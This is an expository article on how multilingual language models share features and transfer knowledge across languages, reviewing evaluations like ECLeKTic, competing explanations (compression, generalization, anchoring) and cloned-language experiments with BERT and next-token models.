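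The evaluation used two scores. Overall success is the share of all cases in which the model answers correctly in both the original language and the other language. The transfer score is the share of questions the model gets right in the original language that it also gets right in the other. The most successful model at the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro, had an overall success of about 41% and a transfer score of 65%.

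The researchers then tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to about 72 billion parameters. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then by only about seven points as size increased another fivefold. Overall success kept rising, mainly because the larger models recalled more facts in the original language.

When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant passage in its original language, it succeeded in 94% of cases, compared with about 35% from memory, so understanding the questions was not the main difficulty. With only the article's title, it succeeded in 47%. This suggests that in some cases the model had stored the fact but needed a cue to retrieve it.

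Even the transfer score tends to be higher for models that answer more accurately. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in German and half the time in Korean. Nothing is lost between the languages, but when the model succeeds in German, it has only a 50% chance of succeeding in Korean, so its transfer score is 50%. If a larger model answers correctly 90% of the time in both languages, its score is 90%, although it transfers the fact no better.

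Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, correct for this by asking every question ten times in each language. They plot the success rate in the other languages against the rate in the original language and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope, which they call the hardness-adjusted transfer score, is 1 if the model does equally well in the original and other languages. The table shows the effect of the correction for two open OpenAI models on the ECLeKTic questions.

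| Measure | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the other languages | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| Transfer score | 53.5% | 61% |
| Hardness-adjusted transfer score | about 0.82 | about 0.82 |

The larger model transfers more between languages on the first two measures, but the third suggests that it only has more knowledge. The adjusted scores have wide margins of error that could hide a small improvement in transfer, but the Gemma 3 models also levelled off on these questions as they grew.

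Transfer did improve with size on academic questions that call for both knowledge and reasoning, where the adjusted score rose from 0.58 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.77 in Gemma 3 27B. Across 20 models, Bajpai and colleagues also found clear progress over time on these questions and on school maths. The newer models had median scores of 0.93 and 0.97 respectively, which left little room for improvement. They found no comparable progress on ECLeKTic. They conclude that how developers train a model probably matters more for transfer than its size. Similarly, feature overlap differed more between model families than within them.

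Other tests of recall give mixed results. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) offers the most support for an effect of size. It reports that larger models transferred facts better in every family tested, with smaller gains at the top of the range. The improvement was clear for films and sports but not for music, where even small models did well. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers removed Persian text about certain subjects from the training data, then asked the model about those subjects in Persian. The model correctly answered 39.9% of the questions that measured transfer from English, compared with about 26% expected from a model with no relevant knowledge, which suggests that some knowledge transferred, but not much.

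### Names in different scripts

Part of the difficulty with facts seems to be recognising names. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) analysed the answers of five large models that write out their reasoning before answering. After adjusting for each model's general ability and how well it read the language of the question, they found that a model was 12 or 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question used the same script as the language the fact came from. Once they accounted for script, whether the two languages were related, or even the same, made no significant difference.

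To test whether names were responsible, they started the model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. Averaged over three models, this improved accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. Training two models on a few hundred examples of how to work out a name's original spelling also gave modest gains. These effects are much smaller than the gap, so names can't be the whole explanation. Still, they show how a model might share general concepts between languages but fail on a particular fact. For example, it could use the same features for "monastery" and "founded" in Serbian and English, yet not recognise the monastery's name in Latin letters.

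This would also help explain why maths transfers so much better than facts. In Bajpai and colleagues' study, the adjusted score on ECLeKTic was 0.79 for languages with the same script and 0.62 for languages with different scripts, while the scores on maths problems were almost identical for both groups. A word problem about eggs depends on common words and general rules, which appear in the training text of every major language.

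### Less interference without more sharing

Most of the improvement with size in *ATLAS* could occur without any increase in sharing, so it is weaker support than it appears for Anthropic's finding that a larger Claude model shares more features. Suppose a model were large enough to keep English and Chinese entirely separate, each as good as in a single-language model. English text would then have no effect on its Chinese, and the transfer score would be exactly 0. A smaller model in which the two languages interfered with each other would have a negative score. The score would therefore rise towards zero as models grew, even if the languages were sharing less and less. Only a score above zero requires the English text to help with Chinese, and Longpre and colleagues found smaller gains in that range.

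The formula for many languages also shows that a falling penalty is not enough to establish that sharing grows with model size. Suppose limited size adds 0.20 to a small model's error and 0.05 to a large model's. Quadrupling the number of languages raises this part of the error by 16% in both, which adds about 0.03 to the small model's error and less than 0.01 to the large one's. The large model's penalty is smaller because it had less of this kind of error to begin with, although the languages crowd each other to the same degree in both models. The formula assumes that the 16% is the same at every size, so it can't rule out growth in sharing.

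Transfer also differs from feature overlap in having a direction. The overlap between Chinese and Persian features is the same whichever language comes first. But across all their language pairs, Longpre and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much one language helped another and how much the second helped the first. Only languages that shared both a family and a script tended to help each other equally. The amount of transfer must therefore depend on more than the number of features two languages share, such as how much the model still has to learn about each language.

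Even a clear rise in transfer is hard to interpret. Gemma 3 did much better on reasoning questions at 27 billion parameters than at 1 billion, yet Karne reported no growth in feature overlap in the same family. The larger model may make better use of the features its languages already share, or its extra training text may have taught it more of each language directly.

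## Three explanations and what each predicts about size

Neither feature overlap nor transfer rises with size in every model family, so an explanation has to cover the exceptions as well as the rise in Claude. In its simplest form, the compression explanation predicts that larger models share fewer features across languages. Generalization predicts that they share more, if size helps a model find more abstract structure. Dominant-language anchoring could predict either more or less sharing.

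### The cost of running out of room

An early version of the compression explanation concerned BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. Its multilingual version learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages, with no information about which words were translations of each other, yet it represented the languages in similar ways. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, proposed that this happened because BERT had a limited number of parameters and, to use them efficiently, had to find structure the languages shared and model it once.

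In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) describe the process in stages. A model first forms separate features for "house", "casa" and "Haus". When it runs out of capacity to memorise everything separately, it merges them into one feature for the concept of a house, which it can turn back into a word in the right language when it writes.

To work out the effect of size, we need a measure of what it costs a model to run short of room. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues provides one. It receives a set of features, squeezes them into a smaller number of dimensions, and tries to read them back. Training minimises

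error = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over many inputs. Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i, x′ᵢ is the strength that the network reads back, and Iᵢ is the feature's importance, meaning how much a mistake about it costs. Suppose that only one feature is present at a time, at full strength. If we leave out a small adjustable offset in each reading, the errors add up to

error = Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ max(0, Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

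where Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, and the second sum covers every pair of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out. A feature with no direction has length 0 and adds its full importance to the error, while a feature with a direction of length 1 adds nothing. The second sum is the cost of interference, which depends on how much two directions overlap. Only positive overlap counts, because the network sets negative readings to zero.

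Suppose every feature has an importance of 1, and a new feature would overlap by 0.1 with some of the existing ones. Leaving the new feature out adds 1 to the loss. Storing it produces two false readings for each overlapping pair, one in each direction, and each false reading adds 0.01. Storing the feature therefore adds 0.8 to the loss if it overlaps with 40 others, which is better than leaving it out, but 1.2 if it overlaps with 60, which is worse.

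This calculation gets less favourable if several features are often present at once, because their false readings add up. With five features, two or more are present in 8% of cases if each is absent 90% of the time, and in 81% of cases if each is absent half the time. Elhage and colleagues report that doubling the network's width (its number of dimensions) doubles the number of features it learns, as long as there are far more features than dimensions.

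### What a model saves by sharing

If a model had to represent 1,000 concepts in three languages, for example, it would need 3,000 features with a separate set for each language. Sharing features across languages would reduce that to 1,003, with 1,000 for the concepts and three to mark which language the text is in.

If the model has room for 1,500 features, it can't store a separate copy of all 1,000 concepts for each of the three languages. It has to share at least 750 concepts across the languages, which leaves room for three copies of each of the other 250. If it has room for 4,000 features, it can store all 3,000 separate copies and have room for 1,000 more features.

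But a model short of room may leave features out instead of merging them. The smaller model could keep 1,000 English features and 500 French ones, and learn nothing else. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, features tended to be either almost fully represented or almost absent, and the frequent ones were represented best. So a small model might share few features because it never learned the rarer languages properly.

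The toy network can also save room without merging features. An English feature for smallness and a French one are almost never active together, since most text is in one language at a time. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to place such features in opposite directions. If "small" points right along a line and "petit" points left, the network can read both correctly, because the reading for the absent one is negative and becomes zero. The two separate features then take up one dimension, just as a shared feature would. The network merged features only when they usually occurred together and there was too little room to keep them apart.

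Saving dimensions is therefore a fairly weak reason to merge translations. A better reason is that the model also has to use each feature. Suppose it applies 20 rules to every concept, such as the rule that the opposite of "small" is "large". Three separate features need 60 rules, while a shared feature needs 20, plus three links from words to the feature and three back. Most of this saving is in parameters, which hold the rules, so the compression explanation is more convincing as a claim about using features than about storing them.

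### Why compression predicts less sharing in larger models

If the training text stays the same while the model grows, the model has less need to save space. In the example, growing from 1,500 places to 2,000 reduces the number of concepts it must share from 752 to 502. At 4,000 places it doesn't have to share any.

Dufter and Schütze drew this conclusion themselves. They reasoned that a BERT with far more parameters than it needed could model each language separately, and a larger version in their experiments scored somewhat lower on their measure of multilinguality. Lim and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why larger Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models gained so little consistency between languages. Anthropic found the reverse in Claude, with more features shared across languages at larger scale.

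This isn't a strict contradiction, because the argument only sets a minimum amount of sharing. A model with 4,000 places could still share all 1,000 concepts, but limited capacity would no longer be the reason. The compression explanation needs another assumption to explain why sharing rises with size.

Larger models may also have more to learn, because developers usually train them on more text, which contains more concepts. The relevant measure is then the room per concept. The table extends the illustrative example, still with three languages.

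| Made-up model | Room for features | Concepts to learn | Fewest concepts it must share | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,500 | 1,000 | 752 | 75% |
| Large, same concepts | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Large, twice as many concepts | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,002 | 50% |
| Large, 3.5 times as many concepts | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,252 | 93% |

The proportion rises only if the number of concepts grows faster than the room for them. Here the break-even point is around 2,670 concepts.

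Training figures make it doubtful that larger models are under more pressure to share features. Gemma 3 1B was trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter and Gemma 3 27B on only about 520. The number of concepts probably grew even more slowly than the amount of text, since new text mostly repeats familiar concepts. If capacity grows in proportion to parameters, the larger model was under much less pressure to share.

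The answer could be different if capacity depends mainly on width. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so a model three times as wide and three times as deep has about 27 times as many parameters but only three times as many dimensions. The larger Gemma was trained on seven times as much text as the smaller one, so by this measure the pressure to share features could have increased. But extra layers also add capacity, and sharing rules saves parameters, so the parameter count seems more relevant. Measuring capacity by width may explain increased sharing in some models, but it doesn't give a general reason to expect more sharing with size.

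The other explanation is that training favours simple solutions even when the model has plenty of room. Many developers use weight decay, which penalises large parameter values. In Liu and colleagues' toy models, changing the strength of this penalty changed how many features the network stored in superposition. Three copies of the same 20 rules would presumably incur a larger penalty than one copy, whatever the size of the model.

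This would explain why a large model shares features at all, but not why it shares more than a small one, unless the preference for simplicity gets stronger with size. It also fits poorly with the lower score of Dufter and Schütze's larger BERT. Because it implies that a model with unlimited room would share too, it drops the main idea of the compression explanation and is closer to the generalization explanation.

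### Learning faster from pooled examples

Under the generalization explanation, a shared feature has an advantage from the start because it can learn from text in every language. Suppose, again for illustration, that a feature for smallness needs 3,000 examples, and that each billion tokens of training text contain 600 in English, 300 in French and 100 in Chinese. A shared feature can learn from all 1,000, so it is ready after 3 billion tokens. A separate English feature would take 5 billion, a French one 10 billion and a Chinese one 30 billion. By then, the shared feature makes most of the predictions that the separate features would improve, so they have little error left to learn from.

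Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out the mathematics of this advantage for a simplified kind of network. One example network had seven groups of inputs, seven groups of outputs and two hidden layers between them. Every route from an input group to an output group used the same connections between the hidden layers. We could think of the groups as languages and these shared connections as the processing of meaning. The researchers trained each input group with only four of the output groups. Every example changed the shared connections, but each group's own parameters changed only when that group was in use. The shared connections therefore learned faster, and after training the network also gave correct answers for the combinations it had not been trained on.

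Every route in this network had to go through the shared connections, so the example shows the speed of shared learning but not a preference for it. Saxe and colleagues argue that learning in general is like a race between pathways, with a bias towards shared ones. Their analysis assumes the network starts with small random parameters.

The race explains why languages would share features even when a model has room to keep them separate. But it predicts little about the effect of model size, because the speed advantage depends on how many languages there are and how much text each has. The generalization explanation predicts more sharing in larger models only if they also find abstract structure that smaller ones miss. A small model can predict a lot from which words tend to follow each other, and those patterns differ between languages. A larger model might also keep track of which character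 in a story knows a secret, which helps with prediction in any language.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this second step more precise in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. They generated sentences in artificial languages from a tree of rules. A symbol at the top represents the most abstract content, and four levels of rules expand it into a sentence of 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules at the upper levels but have different rules and symbols at the lower ones. The best way to predict the next token is to work up the tree from the tokens so far, then back down to the next one. Translations look most alike in the middle of this process, as they do in real models.

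Networks learn these rules from the bottom up. With little training data, a network learns only the lower levels, which differ between the languages, so it has nothing to share. In the experiments, the middle layers became more similar across languages as training data increased. According to the theory, this happens because the network has reached the shared levels. If a larger model learns higher levels of the tree from the same text, it should share more features across languages.

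But Doshi and colleagues' main experiments varied the data rather than the number of parameters. When they used networks with more layers than the calculation required, the pattern just spread over the extra layers. Their theory is good support for the idea that better learning leads to more similarity. Applying it to model size also requires assuming that more parameters lead to better learning, which should hold only while the smaller model is too small for the task. Sharing would then level off once the model has found most of the common structure, which might explain why it rises in some families but not in others.

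### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A broader version of this argument is that all capable models come to represent the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) named this idea after Plato's notion of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. They treat images and texts as different views of the same world, and we can treat English and French texts the same way. They suggest three reasons why models would converge.

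The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If we count each language as a set of tasks, a feature that helps with every language is more likely to survive training than one that helps only with French. This effect depends mainly on how varied the training data is.

Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis is that "bigger models are more likely to converge to a shared representation than smaller models". A larger model can represent a wider range of solutions, so that range is more likely to include the best one, while two small models may each learn a different approximation of it. This attributes sharing across languages to having enough capacity, the opposite of the compression explanation, in which languages share because the model has too little. The argument assumes that a single best representation exists, that there is enough data,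 and that training can find that representation.

A large model could also find many complicated solutions, so the compression explanation needs another assumption. Huh and colleagues supply it with their simplicity bias hypothesis. They propose that networks tend toward simple solutions, and that this tendency gets stronger as models grow. They support this with general research on neural networks rather than with evidence about languages.

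Their main experiment used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely, although the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

Two effects of model size limit what we can conclude from this trend. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with a model's width even when the data are unrelated. Deeper models also score higher when researchers report only the best match among all layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by comparing each score with scores for shuffled pairs. After this correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common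 measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for agreement about nearest neighbours.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned the result for nearest neighbours too. When they searched 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The nearest of so many candidates are much more alike, so the test requires agreement on finer details. The upward trend also levelled off in recent language models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

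These objections are probably weaker for languages. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument requires each view to preserve all the information about the world, and a French translation preserves far more of an English sentence than a caption does of a photograph. But the correction for width applies to any comparison of a large and a small model, and the features shared across languages could also be broad categories. A larger model might use one feature for animals in both English and Chinese but separate features for particular animal idioms.

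### Similar arrangements and shared features

The Platonic hypothesis is about agreement between separate models, while the question here is about features inside one model. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied models that had each learned a single language. Compression and anchoring can't explain any similarity between these models, because no two languages had to share a model's capacity and no model had a dominant language for others to attach to.

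The researchers compared the internal states of these models on translated sentences in nine languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. They then looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's states into another's. After rotation, the nearest state belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, versus 0.2% without it.

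The rotated states also worked inside the other model. When the German model read a question about one country's capital, the researchers replaced its state for that country with the English model's rotated state for a different country. This made the second country's capital a more likely answer in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for states from the German model itself and about 50% for random states. This is strong evidence that text in different languages can lead to similar internal structure without any pressure to save space.

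The evidence that this effect grows with model size is weaker. Similarity rose steadily as the training text for each language increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, but the models with more text were also larger, at 125 million parameters instead of 39 million. Five models from other developers, with about one billion parameters each, had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for the smaller models. They covered different languages and differed in design, so the lower average doesn't show that size reduces similarity.

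The English and German models arranged their concepts in similar ways but used different directions for them, so one model's space had to be rotated to match the other's. They were like two maps of the same city, one with north at the top and the other with east. Because a feature is defined here as a direction or unit, these models had no shared features. The generalization explanation therefore also needs a reason why languages inside a single model would end up with the same directions.

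Doshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise an abstract symbol from a network's states in one artificial language, then tested it on another. If the network's training data had no sentences that mixed the two languages, the classifier did poorly however much data there was, even though the two languages had similar arrangements. With mixed sentences, it succeeded once there was enough data. A tenth as much mixing required about ten times as much data.

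Natural languages have other connections, including names, numerals and punctuation. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports signs of sharing between Finnish and English whether or not the training data included translations. It leaves open whether some of the similarity comes from names that look the same in both languages. Translations therefore don't seem essential, but this result doesn't show that languages with no connections would share features.

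If connections like these are rare in the training text, a model needs a lot of text to learn from them. Larger models are usually trained on more text, so they could share more features even if their extra parameters made no difference.

### Attaching to the most frequent language

Dominant-language anchoring also depends on which features a model learns first. In the pooling example, an English feature for smallness would be ready after 5 billion tokens and a French one only after 10 billion. If the model doesn't pool examples across the two languages at first, perhaps because it has not yet connected them, it will already have an English feature and rules for using it by the time it has seen enough French. Linking "petit" to that feature takes less learning than building a new feature with its own rules.

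Harrasse and colleagues discuss a related idea, the pivot hypothesis, under which models process other languages through representations aligned with English. Riemenschneider and Frank found neurons that responded to a concept in Spanish text, and when they forced those neurons on, the model produced English text about the concept. We would expect this if the feature was originally an English one. We would also expect it if the model had learned the feature from all its languages together and wrote in English by default.

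Greater size could strengthen anchoring because a larger model probably learns more English features and learns them sooner. Languages learned later would then have more features to attach to, including abstract ones that a small model never learns in any language. A larger model may also need fewer examples to link a rare word to an existing feature.

Greater size could make a model rely less on English features when it processes French. As with the compression explanation, the problem is that a larger model has room to give French its own features. It may learn them quickly enough that it never needs the English ones for French. This would fit Lim and colleagues' finding that the middle layers of larger Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models leaned less towards English. More training text could have the same effect, since even a language with a small share of the text would eventually provide enough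 examples for the model to learn features specific to it.

Anchoring therefore doesn't predict a particular effect of size, so neither a rise nor a fall would count strongly against it. It predicts more clearly that a model with a dominant language should have an advantage over one with an equal mixture of languages, as long as the smaller languages have enough text to form the links.

In one of Doshi and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on a fixed total amount of data showed the least similarity between two languages when one was very rare, and the most when they were equally common. This is evidence against the idea that dominance alone promotes sharing. But the languages had no tokens in common and the data contained no mixed sentences, so the network had little opportunity to link the rare language to the common one.

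### Merging features or adding abstract ones

The share of features common to several languages can also rise without any language-specific features merging. A small model might have separate English and French features for many words, along with a few shared abstract ones. A larger model could keep all of these and add features that are useful in both languages, such as ones for irony or a change of topic.

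The table gives illustrative numbers for an English paragraph and its French translation, with the resulting intersection over union (IoU).

| Made-up model | Active only in English | Active only in French | Active in both | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Large, after merging 50 pairs | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Large, with 150 new abstract features | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
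| Large, after merging 50 pairs and adding 150 features to each language | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0.20 |

In the second row, 50 English features have merged with their French equivalents. In the third row, every separate feature remains. The IoU is 0.50 in both cases, so Anthropic's report that sharing more than doubled is compatible with either. In the last row, features have merged but the IoU hasn't changed, because the model has also learned more about each language separately. A flat result, such as Karne's for Gemma 3, therefore doesn't rule out merging.

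Both processes seem to occur in real models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes single-language features in BLOOM that merge during training, and new features for more abstract content, such as the concept of a boss, that work across languages as soon as they appear.

Added features are compatible with all three explanations. The new features might be shared because a second copy would take too much room, because the model learned them from examples in every language, or because it learned them from English text and later connected other languages to them. Added features could also resolve the puzzle about compression, since a larger model could keep more duplicates than a small one, as the capacity argument predicts, and still have a higher proportion of shared features because it has added so many abstract ones.

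This works only if the features a model gains with size are mostly abstract, and the toy network gives a reason to doubt that. When room is short, the network stores the most important features first. Shared features are useful in every language, so they should be among the first stored. The features a larger model adds would then tend to be rare and specific to one language, and the proportion of shared features would fall.

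But that argument is about storing features that the network receives ready-made. A language model has to compute its features from words, and an abstract feature may take several layers to compute. A small model might lack a feature for irony because it can't detect irony, even if it had a spare direction to represent it. In that case, extra size would add mainly abstract features, and the proportion would rise for reasons of computation more than storage.

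## Experiments on limited capacity with duplicated languages

The effect of limited capacity is hard to test with English and French, because nobody knows how much a model could share between them at best. Separate features for "house" and "maison" might be wasteful duplicates, or the two words might differ enough in use to justify the separation. Researchers avoid this problem by duplicating a language. They take a vocabulary of, say, 2,048 tokens and add 2,048 to the number of every token in a text, so that token 853 becomes token 2,901. The cloned language has the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies as the original but no tokens in common with it. Each token starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the model has no initial indication that 853 and 2,901 are the same word.

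With a cloned language, the best way for the model to represent both versions is known in advance. It could connect both versions of each token to the same features and use one set of rules for both, with perhaps one extra feature to record which version it is reading. If the model doesn't share features this way, differences between the languages can't be the reason. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, therefore treat results on cloned languages as a rough upper limit for real languages without shared tokens. A failure to share is more informative than a success, since a model that shares features between two identical languages might still represent English and French separately.

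In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) made the first cloned language, "Fake-English", by shifting the code of every character. They trained a BERT model on English and Fake-English, then used only Fake-English examples to teach it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 78.0% of the time in Fake-English and 77.5% in ordinary English. So a model can transfer a skill almost completely between two copies of a language that share no words.

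### A small and a large BERT

Dufter and Schütze used the same method to test their idea that BERT shares structure because it has few parameters. They trained on an easy-to-read New Testament of about 17,000 sentences and 228,000 words, together with its clone. They compared a small model, with about 1 million parameters and 64 dimensions, to a normal-sized BERT with 88 million parameters, 768 dimensions and the same number of layers.

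They measured sharing with a multilinguality score, the average of four results:

score = ¼ (ρ₀ + ρ₈ + τ₀ + τ₈)

ρ is the fraction of sentences whose nearest sentence in the other language, measured by the model's internal states, is their own copy. τ is the same fraction for single words. The subscripts show whether the fraction is measured at the input to the first layer or at layer 8.

| Measure | Small BERT | Large BERT |
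|---|---|---|
| Sentences, at the input | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Sentences, at layer 8 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Words, at the input | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Words, at layer 8 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Multilinguality score | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The large model's overall score is lower only because it did worse on words. On sentences, which are closer to what a language model normally reads, it did at least as well as the small model. These figures alone would be weak evidence for compression.

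The difference became much larger when Dufter and Schütze removed some hints that the two languages correspond. BERT adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its position in the text, and it normally uses the same lists for every language. The first word of a sentence therefore gets the same list as the first word of the cloned sentence. When the cloned language had its own position lists, the score fell to 0.30 in the small model and 0.01 in the large one.

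BERT also uses technical tokens, such as the one that opens a text, and its training sometimes replaces a word with a random word from either language. Dufter and Schütze gave the clone its own technical tokens and stopped the random replacements. With all three changes, the small model scored 0.12 and the large one 0.00. The large model still predicted its training text very well, so it must have learned the two copies separately.

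These results are the best experimental evidence for the compression explanation. With most of the hints removed, the small model learned some common structure, while the large model learned none. But the hints also mattered a great deal. Separating the position lists lowered the small model's score from 0.70 to 0.30, a much bigger drop than making the model 88 times larger caused.

The two models also differed in learning rate, which was 0.002 for the small one and 0.0001 for the large one, so each update changed the large model's parameters less. Both went through the text 100 times. Dufter and Schütze checked whether the large model with all three changes needed more training, but its score was still zero after 250 passes. Too little training is therefore an unlikely cause, though the learning rate could still have had an effect.

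In both models with the hints left in place, sharing arose late, when predictions had almost stopped improving. The small model's score rose while it was still getting better at predicting new text, but most of the large model's rise came after it had begun to memorise the training text and was getting worse at predicting other text. Dufter and Schütze suggest that sharing begins when a model is forced to use its parameters efficiently. This explanation fits the small model, but it is odd for the large one, which had 88 million parameters and a single short book to learn. The training included mild weight decay, so a slow drift towards simpler solutions would explain the large model's late rise at least as well.

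### Too large for how much text?

Dufter and Schütze called the large model overparameterised, meaning that it had more parameters than its task required. Its training text contained 456,000 words, including the clone, so it had nearly 200 parameters per word. Even the small BERT had two parameters per word. The large model had roughly 100,000 times less text per parameter than Gemma 3 27B, although it trained on its text 100 times.

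The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a larger Claude should share less across languages than a smaller one. Dufter and Schütze thought it would be difficult in practice to build a model too large for 104 Wikipedias, and suspected that multilingual BERT, with 178 million parameters, might be too small for them. When they moved on to English, German and Hindi Wikipedia text, they dropped the small model because it performed poorly, so they never repeated the size comparison on natural languages.

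Later work sometimes leaves out this qualification. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) cites the BERT experiments for the general claim that overparameterised models may keep languages in separate spaces, while smaller models are forced into language-neutral representations. Whether a model is overparameterised depends on how much text it is trained on, and few developers would now train a large model on as little as those experiments used.

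### Depth and parameter count

K and colleagues had already varied the size of BERT models with far more text, up to a gigabyte each of Russian and Fake-English Wikipedia. They trained each model on the sentence-judging task in Fake-English and tested it in Russian. Because of the cloning, shared tokens could not have contributed to the result. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of their models.

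| Layers | Parameters | Fake-English | Russian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 million | 66.6 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| 6 | 139 million | 78.3 | 63.1 | 15.2 |
| 24 | 139 million | 78.9 | 67.6 | 11.3 |
| 12 | 4 million | 65.5 | 46.6 | 18.9 |
| 12 | 30 million | 76.6 | 61.4 | 15.2 |
| 12 | 133 million | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 283 million | 79.6 | 65.4 | 14.2 |

The first three models have almost the same number of parameters, but the gap between the languages halves as the number of layers rises from 1 to 24. Part of this change could occur because a model that has barely learned the task has less to transfer. We can correct for that by counting only accuracy above 33%, the level expected from guessing among three answers. The 1-layer model then keeps about 35% of its above-chance accuracy in Russian and the 24-layer model about 75%, so the deeper model still transfers better.

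In the 12-layer models, the gap shrinks as the parameter count grows to 133 million, then widens by less than a point at 283 million. K and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum number of parameters, beyond which the exact number matters less than depth. These results don't clearly show the harm that the compression explanation predicts from extra capacity.

Extra layers seem more likely to help because working out the meaning of a sentence takes several steps, as the generalization explanation assumes, than because they increase the pressure to compress. Deeper models with the same number of parameters are narrower, so if capacity depends on the number of dimensions, the 24-layer model was under the most pressure to share. But the 12-layer models differ only in width, and the wider ones transferred better or about as well. All of these models learned from the same text, unlike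 those of Harrasse and colleagues, so differences in training data can't explain the advantage of depth.

### Up to eight copies of the same language

Experiments from May 2026 tested the effect of scarcity more directly, using models that predict the next token, as Claude does. The researchers cloned English web text to make up to eight copies of the language, including the original. With a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, token t became token 16,384 × j + t in copy j, where j runs from 0 to 7. The models came in six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers call a failure to share between copies "compartmentalization".

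Adding a copy of a language lengthens the model's list of tokens but leaves its layers the same size. If the model used the same features for every copy, eight copies would be about as easy to learn as one. If it used separate features for each copy, the copies would compete for capacity in the same layers.

The prediction error rose with the number of copies. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, it was 3.93 for one copy and about 4.09 for two. An error of 3.93 is equivalent to choosing among 51 equally likely tokens, and 4.09 to choosing among about 60. In four of the smaller model sizes, which differed only in width, the error stayed higher with two copies than with one.

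These models were very small relative to their training data. Each trained on about 131 billion tokens, which for the 14.7-million-parameter model is roughly 8,900 tokens per parameter, 17 times as many as for Gemma 3 27B. According to the compression explanation, such limited capacity should make sharing most likely, especially between identical languages. Yet the models kept the duplicates separate, even though this made their predictions worse.

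Schäfer and colleagues got a similar result with two equally common copies of English. They measured token efficiency, the number of single-language training tokens that one token of a language is worth in multilingual training. If the model shared everything, it would learn as much from the other copy as from the same one, and token efficiency would be 2. In their model of 85 million parameters it was 0.89, so adding the second copy slightly hurt learning. With two and three times as much text, it fell to 0.73 and 0.64. More text increases competition for the same number of parameters, but it did not lead to more sharing.

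K and colleagues' BERT, by contrast, transferred its skill between two copies almost perfectly, possibly because BERT's training contains the hints that Dufter and Schütze later removed, including the replacement of some words with random words from the other language. Next-token models are trained without these replacements. The studies also measured different things. A model could transfer a skill learned in a short period of extra training, yet still have used a lot of extra text to learn each copy's vocabulary and grammar separately.

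### A shared solution that training misses

High error with several copies might mean that the network has no way to handle them all with the same parameters. The eight-copy experiments ruled this out in two ways.

One experiment changed only the tokens' starting values. All copies of a token started with the same random numbers instead of each having its own, so "dog" began in the same place in each language. Training then went almost exactly as it did with a single copy, and the penalty disappeared. Another experiment took a model that had finished training on one copy and duplicated its token entries to make a model of two, four or eight copies. Its error rose briefly, but it recovered within about 2,000 training steps, compared with the million steps of its original training.

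So a solution with no penalty exists and is stable once the model has it, but ordinary training from a random start doesn't reach it. This is a serious problem for the simple compression explanation, because training may not find a shared arrangement even if it would save room and improve predictions.

The copies probably stay separate because training moves in small steps, each of which has to reduce the error. If the model has learned separate features and rules for two copies, moving the second "dog" slightly towards the first would make the second copy's rules work less well on it, while the first copy's rules would not yet work on it. Predictions would get worse before they got better. To avoid this, many words and rules would have to move together.

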